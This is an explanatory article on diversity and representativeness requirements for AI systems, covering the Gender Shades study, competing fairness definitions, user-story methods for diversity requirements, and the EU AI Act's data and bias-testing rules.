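# Diversity and representativeness requirements in AI system design

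## What diversity and representativeness requirements are

A diversity or representativeness requirement is a condition that some part of the work of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system be varied enough or represent the people the system will affect. That part may be the training data, the tests, the results or the people who take part in decisions. For example, a requirement might be "The test set shall contain at least 500 faces of each skin type." "The system shall be fair" is only a principle, because an engineer cannot tell from it what to build or when the work is done.

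### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) began by examining two face-analysis benchmarks, the fixed sets of test cases on which developers compare their systems. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, held photographs of 500 public figures, and its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse. Adience was a benchmark for classifying faces by sex and age. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale of six skin types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. A program could misclassify every darker-skinned woman and still score above 92% on either benchmark.

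So they built another test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the skin-type scale, which brought the share of darker-skinned women to 21.3%. Then they ran three commercial services that label a face as female or male on the portraits. The figures below are the percentages of faces each service labelled wrongly.

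| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The results in the first column look good enough to sell, but those in the second do not. Neither sex nor skin type alone explains the second column, since Face++ performed best on darker-skinned men. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more attributes together, and they accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors.

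To check whether poor photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people of both lighter and darker skin. Every error that Microsoft's service made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. They could not check the companies' training data, because none of the three disclosed it. The study therefore makes it plausible that unbalanced training data caused the errors, but did not test this directly. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though it was still the highest of the four groups in every system.

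Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to report accuracy for each subgroup and to close the gaps. This defined fairness as roughly equal accuracy across groups, which an outsider can check without seeing any code. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists "equality of accuracy" among the formal definitions of fairness and credits it to their paper, *Gender Shades*.

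The services offered only two labels, which Buolamwini and Gebru themselves call a reductionist view of gender that leaves out transgender people. Equal accuracy on those labels doesn't show whether two are enough, or whether anyone should sort faces by gender.

### Diversity, representativeness, inclusion and fairness

Writers on responsible AI often use these words interchangeably. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) criticise this habit because each word requires a different measurement.

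Diversity is how much the members of a set differ on chosen attributes, and it can be measured from the set alone. Representativeness is how well a set stands for a particular population, called the reference population. The term has no meaning until someone names that population and the attributes that matter. Even then, its meaning varies. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace uses that range from "typical" through "a miniature of the whole" to "includes everyone". One practical distinction is between reflection, where groups appear in proportion to their share of the population, and coverage, where every relevant group appears in useful numbers whatever its share. The parliamentary benchmark is designed for coverage and does not mirror the population of any country.

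Inclusion concerns how people are involved in the process or represented in the result. Zowghi and da Rimini (2023), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, define it as proactively involving the people who affect a system or are affected by it. Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, use the word more narrowly, for how well a set of results fits a particular user. Their example is a set of images for the query "construction worker" that is diverse because it shows several genders and skin colours. It is not very inclusive for a woman looking for someone like herself in that trade, because the men appear at work on realistic modern sites, while the women and people of other genders appear as historic nostalgia, toys, clip art or bystanders.

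Fairness concerns how people are treated, such as who gets a loan or who bears the errors. Discussions of fairness usually centre on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which law or policy forbids unjustified differences in treatment. A diversity or representativeness requirement can also use attributes that are not protected. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories shift between countries and over time, and people within one category vary widely in appearance.

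### Three concepts of diversity

Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, use "diversity" as an umbrella term for three concepts. A group is diverse in the egalitarian sense, the plain sense given above, when its members are spread evenly over the categories. It is diverse in the representative sense when its make-up matches that of a reference population. In the normic sense, one category is treated as the norm, often the socially dominant one, and a group is more diverse the fewer of its members belong to that category. Only the normic sense allows for a phrase like "a diverse candidate", because the other two depend on how a group's members are distributed across categories.

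Suppose a city's population is 40% group A and 20% each groups B, C and D. Group A has long governed the city, and group D has long been excluded from power. The city wants a panel of twenty people to advise on an AI system and is considering three proposals.

| Panel | A | B | C | D | Egalitarian: chance that two random draws differ | Representative: seats to change to match the city | Normic: share outside A |
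| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 0 | 60% |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| Tilted | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.56 | 8 | 100% |

The egalitarian score is Blau's index, a common measure in social science, which equals one minus the sum of the squared category shares. It ranks the equal panel first, then the proportional, then the tilted. The representative measure ranks the proportional panel first, then the equal, then the tilted. The normic measure ranks the tilted panel first, then the equal, then the proportional. Each measure gives a different ranking, so an instruction to "pick the most diverse panel" doesn't determine which panel to choose.

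These numbers adapt an example from Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, who also compare the tilted panel with its mirror image, which has twelve A's, four B's, four C's and no D's. Blau's index is 0.56 for both, though one panel excludes the powerful and the other excludes the marginalised. On Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's own population figures, the tilted panel is the less representative of the two, because it is eight seats away from proportional representation and its mirror image is four seats away. They nevertheless suggest that the tilted panel might count as more representative.

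Each concept has its own rationale. People who want a group to solve hard problems tend to favour egalitarian diversity, because a wider range of approaches makes it more likely that someone finds a good one. Representative diversity appeals to democratic ideals, though Steel and colleagues note that it can also serve accuracy. For example, a news programme that gives climate scientists and climate sceptics equal time is diverse in the egalitarian sense but misleading about the state of the science. The rationale for normic diversity is that groups long excluded from decisions are owed a place in them, and may see faults that the people in charge miss.

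Selection rules often combine proportional representation with extra places for some groups. When organisers in British Columbia recruited members of the public to deliberate on a bank of human tissue for research, they roughly followed the census but reserved at least two places each for First Nations people and for people with genetic or chronic disabilities. This was more than either group's share of the population would have given it, and the organisers did it because the policy could affect these groups disproportionately.

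### Where a requirement can attach

The same demand for diversity or representativeness means different work depending on which part of a project it governs.

- Training data, the examples from which a model learns. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite image datasets with little geographic spread, which led classifiers to mislabel bridegrooms from Pakistan more often than bridegrooms from the US.
- Test data. The parliamentary benchmark is a case: it changed no system, only what a tester could see.
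- Performance by group, such as a ceiling on the error rate for darker-skinned women.
- Outputs: the pictures that an image search returns for "surgeon", or the people to whom an advertising system shows a job.
- The people consulted, from the residents who will live with a system to the raters who label its data.
- The development team. Zowghi and da Rimini recommend that data science teams be as diverse as the populations their systems will affect.

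Zowghi and da Rimini group diversity and representativeness requirements into five "pillars" (humans, data, process, system and governance). Governance covers the rules and oversight around a project.

Meeting a diversity requirement at one stage of design does not meet it at the others. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention a healthcare algorithm whose designers used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less, and the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. Adding more records of Black patients would have reinforced this error. It came from how the designers had posed the problem, and a requirement about whom to consult at that stage might have caught it.

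### Parity and odds

Two formal definitions dominate discussion of performance and outputs for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) formally defines equalised odds, which holds when the groups have the same true positive rate (the share approved among people who merit approval) and the same false positive rate (the share approved among people who do not). If Ŷ is the decision, Y the true outcome and A the group, demographic parity means that Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. Equalised odds means that, for each value of y (0 or 1), Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group a.

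Take a lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Would repay | Would default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 48 of 60 approved | 4 of 40 approved |
| Group 2 | 24 of 30 approved | 7 of 70 approved |

In both groups the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, so equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity does not hold, because the lender approves 52 applicants in the first group and 31 in the second. The ratio is about 0.6, below the threshold in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a hiring guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

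Suppose the lender raises the second group's approvals to 52. Even if it finds all six of the good borrowers it had turned down, the other fifteen new loans go to people who will default, and the group's false positive rate rises from 10% to 31%. Even a lender with perfect foresight would fail demographic parity, because it would approve 60 applicants from the first group and 30 from the second. Equalised odds always permits a perfect classifier, but demographic parity rules one out whenever the outcome is correlated with group membership, as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) states.

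*Gender Shades* inspired a different criterion, equality of accuracy. The lender decides correctly for 84 people in the first group and 87 in the second, so the table narrowly fails this criterion even though it satisfies equalised odds.

The example favours equalised odds by assuming that the lender's records show who would truly repay. If the recorded outcome is skewed, as medical cost was when used to measure medical need, a system can satisfy equalised odds according to the records and still disadvantage a group. Unlike equalised odds, demographic parity does not depend on the recorded outcome.

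Parity also measures representativeness, since it compares the make-up of the people selected with that of the pool they came from. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against interpreting a gap in selection rates the same way for representativeness as for discrimination. A gap means the selection has failed if the aim was to mirror the pool, but it is only grounds for suspecting discrimination, and someone still has to examine how the decisions were made.

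### Justice and performance

People defend all these requirements on two grounds. The first is that justice requires those who build a system to make it work for everyone it judges and to give those people a voice in it, especially those who had none in earlier institutions. The second is that the requirements make systems work better.

The first ground might apply to many cases. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, reviewed two public databases of AI incidents, which had 551 and 575 entries when they collected them in 2023. They classed almost half of the incidents they analysed as related to diversity and inclusion, with race, gender and age the most frequent attributes. Because the figure covers only incidents recorded in the databases, it doesn't measure how often AI systems cause harm in use, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as related. Still, it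 suggests that the problem extends well beyond face analysis.

The performance ground is an empirical claim, and the evidence for development teams is mixed. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga summarise reviews that pool many studies of workplace groups, in which the overall effect of social diversity on performance ranges from positive to slightly negative, depending on the task and the setting. They also discuss an experiment in which engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematics scores. There was no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code, and most of the bias in the predictions came from biased training data. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that the engineers worked alone, on a fixed task, with the names of the variables obscured, so the experiment could not show the effects of working in a diverse team.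 The objection is fair, but it leaves the benefit of team diversity untested in this setting.

Requirements based on performance can differ from those based on people's right to be heard. If an ethnic group makes up 2% of a population, 2% of the training data may be far too little to make a model accurate for its members, and a developer aiming for that accuracy should collect more of their data until the errors stop falling. For a citizens' panel with a democratic mandate, 2% of the seats is the natural starting point, and giving the group more needs a further argument, such as a history of exclusion or a special stake in the outcome. A finding that consulting a community did nothing for accuracy would undercut a requirement based on performance, but would barely weaken one based on the community's right to be heard.

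Concerns about performance and justice can lead to different remedies for police use of face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to be subjected to face recognition searches. Software that recognises their faces better would address the performance concern. Justice might instead require fewer searches, or a way for people to refuse them and seek redress, which changing the make-up of a dataset cannot provide.

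## Writing a requirement that can be tested

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system must do, for whom and how well, and write this down precisely enough for a developer to build the system and a tester to check it.

Fairness requirements are rarely written precisely enough to test. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A tester could not check this because both terms are undefined. Fair treatment might mean equal approval rates, equal rates of mistaken refusal or something else, and "financial background" might cover income, employment or address, any of which can act as a proxy for a protected attribute. The paper recommends that the writer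 specify the people to protect, the protected attributes, the attributes that the system may justifiably use even if this disadvantages a group (such as eyesight for a driving test), and the definition of fairness that applies.

Someone has to notice that a requirement is missing before anyone can fill in those blanks. *Operationalising Diversity and Inclusion Requirements for AI Systems* (Bano, Zowghi, Gervasi and Shams, 2023) presents a method for identifying missing requirements.

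### From guidelines to themes

The method starts from published advice, but the team found much of it unusable as written. Some was circular, some was too vague or too specific to one attribute, and some ignored a project's limited resources.

They drew on 45 challenges from 48 academic papers published between 2017 and 2022, and 46 guidelines from reports and other literature outside academic journals. They organised these under Zowghi and da Rimini's five pillars: governance, humans (who takes part), data (bias in collecting and using data), process (how a team develops and updates the system) and system (testing and monitoring the product).

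They then merged repetitive entries, such as "imbalance of gender representation", "under-representation of marginalized groups" and two entries about the make-up of development and research teams, which became a single theme on representation. This cut the 45 challenges to 21 themes and the 46 guidelines to 42. Merging the two lists left 23 themes: seven under humans, six under data, three under process, four under system and three under governance. The themes are prompts, not yet requirements. An analyst who reads "Accessibility Assessment" still has to ask who would be unable to use the system.

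The literature search left a gap in the list. *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2023) excluded "bias" and "fairness" from its search terms because adding them raised the results in one digital library from 92 articles to 669,305. The academic half of the material therefore comes mainly from papers that use the vocabulary of diversity and inclusion, while much of the work on measuring unequal errors uses the vocabulary of bias and fairness. The review also counts 55 challenges in the same 48 papers, not 45, so the exact numbers matter less than the range of topics.

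### The user story template

Software teams often record what people want from a product as user stories, which are one-sentence descriptions of a need and the reason for it. Bano and her co-authors adapted the usual format to diversity and inclusion:

*As a [person with some diverse attribute], I want [an artefact, process or action] to [behave in a certain way], so that [reason].*

The contents of the brackets come from the pillars. The person can be a developer, a user, a policy maker or someone who never uses the system but is affected by it. The artefact can be the AI system, its training data or the feedback it collects. The process can be development, operation or governance.

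To count as a diversity and inclusion requirement, a user story must mention a protected attribute, either in the role ("a non-binary user") or in the behaviour (audible feedback, which serves people with impaired vision). The attribute can also describe a majority group, because the team takes inclusion to mean listing every point of view.

A story must also be about something the project controls. A start-up cannot set national education policy, so a story about that policy is no use to its developers. Similarly, a team that receives anonymous feedback cannot require it to be demographically representative, however desirable that would be.

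The control condition usefully excludes wishes that nobody on the project can act on. The attribute condition is much looser, because it allows law, company policy, social expectations or even personal values to determine which attributes count as protected.

### The exercise with four experts

Four researchers (three women and one man) working in requirements engineering, ethical AI or diversity tried the themes and the template on two systems described on paper. One was an office entry system that recognises employees' faces, opens the door, logs their hours and alerts security when it fails to recognise someone. The other was a voice assistant that transcribes doctors' notes, gives a first reading of test results and talks staff through medical procedures.

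Their stories described specific users, such as a woman who wears a niqab and wanted the door to recognise her by her eyes, and a firefighter who wanted it to recognise someone in heavy uniform. For the voice assistant, they wrote about a doctor with a stammer, a doctor whose voice Covid had damaged, and a mother whose two-year-old babbles while she gives commands.

The attribute condition is also loose. Of the twelve published stories about the entry system, five identify the speaker only by occupation and one only as a smoker. One of those five speakers is a chief executive who wants reports on employees' off-site hours. This story counts as a diversity requirement only if being a chief executive is a protected attribute.

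The team gave the same themes, template and descriptions to GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and asked for at least one story per theme. Its stories for the entry system covered commonly discussed attributes such as race, gender, religion, age and disability, and included nothing like the smoker or the firefighter. For the medical assistant, nearly all of the experts' stories were about whether the assistant would understand the person speaking, while several of GPT-4's were about patients, such as addressing non-binary patients correctly or warning when a drug might conflict with a patient's religious beliefs.

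Bano and her co-authors conclude that the two sources complement each other. That seems reasonable, but a simulated persona is not testimony from the person it imitates. The evidence is thin. The same four researchers did both exercises and compared the stories by reading them, without outside raters. No group worked without the themes and the template, so the exercise cannot show whether either helped. Nobody built the systems or measured whether the stories would have changed how those systems treated people.

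### The trial at SEEK

The template's next test was at SEEK, which runs online job markets across the Asia-Pacific region. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI for Recruitment* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop the researchers held there with product owners, data scientists and staff who oversee responsible AI. The group worked on two features: a badge that tells job seekers they may be a strong applicant for a role, and a tool that summarises job advertisements.

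Participants wrote stories and voted on them. Of the published stories about the summaries, the one with the most votes (six) came from a hirer who wanted a summary that would encourage a diverse range of candidates to click. A request for personalised summaries came second with four votes. No story about a specific group, such as people with disabilities or non-native English speakers, got more than three.

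One problem raised in the discussion was that the developers judged the summarising tool by how closely it matched summaries that people had written, so it could score well by reproducing those people's biases. For the badge, participants recommended extending the monitoring beyond gender to minority applicants, including First Nations candidates. They also recognised that companies often lack the data on protected attributes needed for such monitoring.

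About six months later, the researchers interviewed eight participants. Six said the workshop had made them more aware of diversity and inclusion in AI, but only three felt better able to put them into practice. Seven would support a formal process for doing so. None recalled seeing the workshop's notes and recommendations, and one said their team had put other functional requirements first.

The trial shows that product teams can use the template to find real problems. Bano and colleagues measured only what participants remembered and felt, so we can't tell whether either feature became fairer to job seekers. The answers may also be too favorable, since the interviewees knew who had run the workshop and two of the paper's five authors worked at SEEK.

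### Adding an acceptance criterion

A few of the published stories describe a feature that a tester can check is present, such as reading a doctor's instructions back aloud. Most require a system to recognise someone "accurately" or "properly" but give no figure, so they lack an acceptance criterion, the measurable condition for deciding whether the system meets the requirement.

One expert story is about an Asian woman with dark skin who wants the entry system to identify her correctly so that she does not miss work or look unprofessional. A criterion for this story might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

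| Part | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Metric | False rejection rate: the share of registered employees whom the door fails to recognise at the first attempt |
| Threshold | Below 2% in every group, with the door mistaking one person for another in at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons within each group |
| Groups | Darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men |
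| Test set | 500 volunteers per group, all new to the developer, each making one attempt at the installed cameras |
| Confidence level | 95%: a group passes with at most 4 rejections out of 500 |
| On failure | No launch for anyone until a new version passes with new volunteers; after launch, a card reader beside every camera |

The threshold has two parts because a developer could reduce rejections just by making the system less strict, which would let in more strangers. The test compares people only with others in the same group because a system is most likely to confuse people who look alike. A limit on errors is also safer here than a limit on the gap between groups, which a developer could meet by making the system less accurate for everyone.

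The limit is four rejections out of 500, rather than the ten that would be exactly 2%, because a system can pass by luck. If the true rejection rate for a group were 2%, there would be about a 3% chance of four rejections or fewer and about a 6.5% chance of five or fewer, so four is the highest limit that keeps the risk of wrongly passing the system below 5%. The developer has to aim for a rate well below 2%, because even a system that really rejects 1% of a group would fail the test for that group more often than not.

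The choice of groups is debatable because the table uses only skin type and sex, and the woman in the story is both Asian and dark-skinned. If most of the darker-skinned volunteers were of African descent, the system could pass the test and still work poorly for many South Asian women. The team would have to add ethnicity to the table or make sure the volunteers include dark-skinned Asian women.

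The last row comes from the reason in the story, and an accuracy figure alone would not have led anyone to it. Even a system that passes will sometimes reject an employee who is trying to get to work, and this one then alerts security. She can still get in with her card, but using it should also stop the alert, and the system should log her arrival from her first attempt.

### When requirements conflict

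The experts' stories also conflict with one another. A manager wants reports on the team's movements during the day, while a transgender employee wants the system to respect their privacy. Recognising a woman by her eyes alone gives the system less information, which may make it easier for someone else to pass as her. The criterion above also conflicts with privacy, because testing by skin type and sex means recording both for 2,000 people.

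Bano and colleagues (2023) suggest treating such conflicts as engineers treat those between non-functional requirements, which concern how well a system works (its speed, security or ease of use) rather than which tasks it performs. Engineers rarely satisfy these requirements completely. They decide what level is good enough for each, work out which requirements help or hinder one another, and agree on what to give up. Bano and colleagues also identify conflicts between their own themes, such as between privacy and openness about data, and between inclusive design and simplicity, but they do not work through a case.

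For the niqab story, the team might first fix the rate at which the door mistakes one person for another, since security depends on it. They would then measure how often the door recognises women by their eyes at that setting. If it recognises too few of them, a card would still meet the goal in the "so that" part of the story, which is for the woman to enter without uncovering her face. GPT-4's story about an employee with impaired vision specifies such an alternative. The team should still record that face recognition failed to meet the niqab wearer's need, because otherwise "use the card" could become the answer for every group that the cameras serve badly.

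### Munn's charge and Lundgren's reply

All this assumes that turning ethical principles into requirements is worth the effort. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that the principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because people who agree on "fairness" disagree about what it demands, so a company can define the word to suit a product it has already designed. They are isolated because the industry and the degrees that lead into it pay little attention to ethics. They are toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. Munn cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no discernible effect on their decisions.

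Munn expects attempts to put the principles into practice to be "difficult or even impossible", and considers the effort dangerous because it takes money and expertise from better work. That work includes broader efforts, such as consulting the communities that AI harms, and narrower ones that rely on "measurable metrics and discrete goals". As an example of the narrower kind, Munn cites Buolamwini and Gebru's face dataset balanced by sex and skin type.

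The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied that ethical guidelines are immature, not useless. Lundgren argues that they should treat ethics as a matter of trade-offs and require developers to make explicit choices and disclose them. A guideline only has to let someone who is not an ethicist determine whether a project has satisfied it, so it does not need to contain a technical design. Lundgren also defends some of the vagueness that Munn attacks, because reasonable measures of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, Ramadan and colleagues recount that journalists at ProPublica criticized COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, for unequal error rates, and its maker answered that it was equally accurate across groups. A general principle of fairness can cover both measures, as long as the guideline requires the developer to choose one and defend the choice.

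Munn and Lundgren disagree less about measurement than they seem to. An acceptance criterion for the entry system is both the kind of narrow, measurable goal that Munn recommends and the kind of explicit choice that Lundgren wants. Munn is right that the 2%, the groups and the card reader did not come from the principle of fairness. But people had to agree that the door should work for everyone before they had any reason to work out those details. Munn's point that principles lack enforcement is harder to answer, and Lundgren concedes that guidelines need to be enforced from outside.

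### Fairness requirements in practice

Teams still have to weigh a well-written user story against everything else they could build. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 pairs of students rated 24 user stories for a bank's loan system from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight of the stories promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight were neutral.

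To study team diversity, the researchers compared pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ member to the other pairs. The first group rejected more of the eight risky stories (an average of 5.2 against 4.3) but gave top priority to fewer of the stories that would promote fairness (1.7 against 2.2). With so few pairs and no significance tests, these differences don't support the claim in the paper's title. The low scores in both groups are more striking, because the students rejected most of the risky stories but left most of the fair ones in the middle of the list, where a busy team might never reach them.

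Interviews with practitioners suggest that this happens in industry too. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose AI projects spanned 23 countries. Ten said their organisations did not officially document fairness requirements. Twelve described little or no fairness evaluation, eleven used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy instead, and only three used explicit fairness metrics. One researcher said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, a test that the face-analysis services in *Gender Shades* would have passed.

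The sample is small and came from personal contacts and a LinkedIn post, so these numbers are not industry-wide rates. But the recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the volunteers are less likely to have been unusually interested in it. Practice also varied, with a few participants saying they would postpone a deadline to deal with a fairness problem and another calling fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

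A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness would lose priority unless someone had "explicitly framed" it as a product requirement. The manager's team already did much of what the literature recommends. They discussed fairness when planning their work, recorded it in their project software and broke down results by gender, age and region. A developer on another project said there had been no trade-off to make because nobody had required fairness.

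## What laws and standards demand

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require representative training and test data for some systems from December 2027. Providers must meet this requirement, meaning those who develop a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name. It covers only "high-risk" systems, which are those listed in an annex to the Act, such as AI for sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

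### Article 10, clause by clause

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reprints the rules that a provider selling a CV-ranking tool to employers across the EU will have to meet.

Article 10(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to address where their data came from, how they were labelled, what is missing, and what the data are assumed to "measure and represent". Examining that last assumption might have exposed the flaw in the healthcare algorithm that treated the cost of past care as medical need. Providers must also look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. Article 10(2) doesn't specify which groups to compare, how to measure bias or how large a difference requires action.

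The central phrase is in Article 10(3), which requires training, validation and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. For the CV tool, the reference population could be past applicants, everyone who might apply or the whole workforce, and these differ if an employer's reputation has kept some people from applying. The word "sufficiently" also leaves open whether the provider should aim for reflection or coverage. Suppose the provider has 10,000 past applications, 200 of them from people with disabilities, and sets aside a tenth for testing. Even if 2% matches disabled people's share of applicants, the test set would contain only about 20 of their applications. If all 20 were qualified, the difference between wrongly rejecting 10% and 20% of them would be two people.

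A provider has some control over which population its data must represent, because the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that describes its tool as suitable for graduate recruitment in Ireland has a much smaller population to represent than one that advertises it for any job in Europe. This is reasonable if employers respect the limit, but it also lets a provider meet the requirement by narrowing the description instead of collecting more data.

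The next sentence of Article 10(3) requires the datasets to have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people "in relation to whom" the system will be used. For the CV tool, these are the applicants, not the recruiters who operate it. The Act does not name the properties, which might include the number of people in each group, the accuracy of the labels or the range of careers within a group. Article 10(3) also does not name any groups or mention intersectional ones. It allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard. Read literally, this could let a provider offset a test set that omits a group with a training set that includes it, and testing would then miss the system's errors on that group.

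Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires the data to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A CV tool trained in Germany may misread Portuguese qualifications (geographical), and one trained on office jobs may misjudge warehouse workers (contextual). Applicants who now write their CVs with a chatbot behave differently from those in older records (behavioural). A tool built to suggest candidates has a different function from one that rejects them (functional). The clause doesn't specify whether the provider must retrain the tool for each setting or only test it there. For systems that involve no training, Article 10 applies only to the test data.

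The Act comes closest to an acceptance criterion in Article 9(8), which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. The provider must therefore choose a figure before testing, as in the example of the office door, but it could choose 2%, 5% or any other figure it can defend as appropriate. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. If the provider judges that breakdown inappropriate, a buyer may get only the overall figure and not learn how well the tool works for older applicants.

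### New dates for high-risk systems

EU lawmakers amended these rules before they took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) moved the date for the listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

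Legislators delayed the requirements mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were behind schedule. Without the standards, providers would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" meant and defend that guess to a regulator. The people assessed with these systems in the meantime bear the consequences of the delay.

The rules will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a CV tool put on the market in November 2027 without its provider ever having to meet Article 10, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

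### Article 4a and sensitive data

Testing whether the CV tool rejects Roma applicants more often requires knowing which applicants are Roma. Ethnicity is special category data, the personal data that European law protects most strictly. The category also covers health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics. It doesn't include sex or age, so a provider can compare applicants by either under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare them by ethnicity or most disabilities.

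The AI Act originally provided one in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems only. The omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special category data "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". They must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
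- technical limits restrict any re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
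- the provider's records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would serve.

These conditions are worded almost exactly as in the old paragraph, but Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system, such as the employer) and to the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They too must meet the six conditions, and the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

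The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 had gone further. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider exception in principle, because undetected bias can harm many more people than checking for it does and no list of high-risk systems can be complete, but they objected to the weaker test of necessity.

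| Who processes the data | Old Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Adopted Article 4a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Deployers, and providers of other AI | Not covered | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |

The EDPB and EDPS also wanted the exception for lower-risk systems limited to cases where the possible harm was serious enough to justify using such data. They asked for examples and for clarity on whether the new article required providers to look for bias or only permitted it. The legislators restored strict necessity throughout. They added one example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, and specified that the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction." They did not add an explicit test of seriousness, so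 providers of lower-risk systems still have to judge which biases qualify for the exception.

Two of the conditions protect applicants, whose ethnicity could be used to harm them, but they could also make independent and repeated testing harder. If no other party may see the data, a provider can't simply send applicants' ethnicities to an outside auditor. If the provider must delete the data once it has corrected a bias, it may have to collect them again to find out whether the bias has come back.

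Article 4a is in the first chapter of the Act, which already applies, so providers can use sensitive data to test for bias now, well before Article 10 requires such testing. For systems outside the high-risk categories, the Act allows companies to test for ethnic bias but does not require it.

### The standards that should supply the numbers

EU product laws often set broad duties and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding legal duty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this "presumption of conformity" begins only after the Commission has checked the published standard against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

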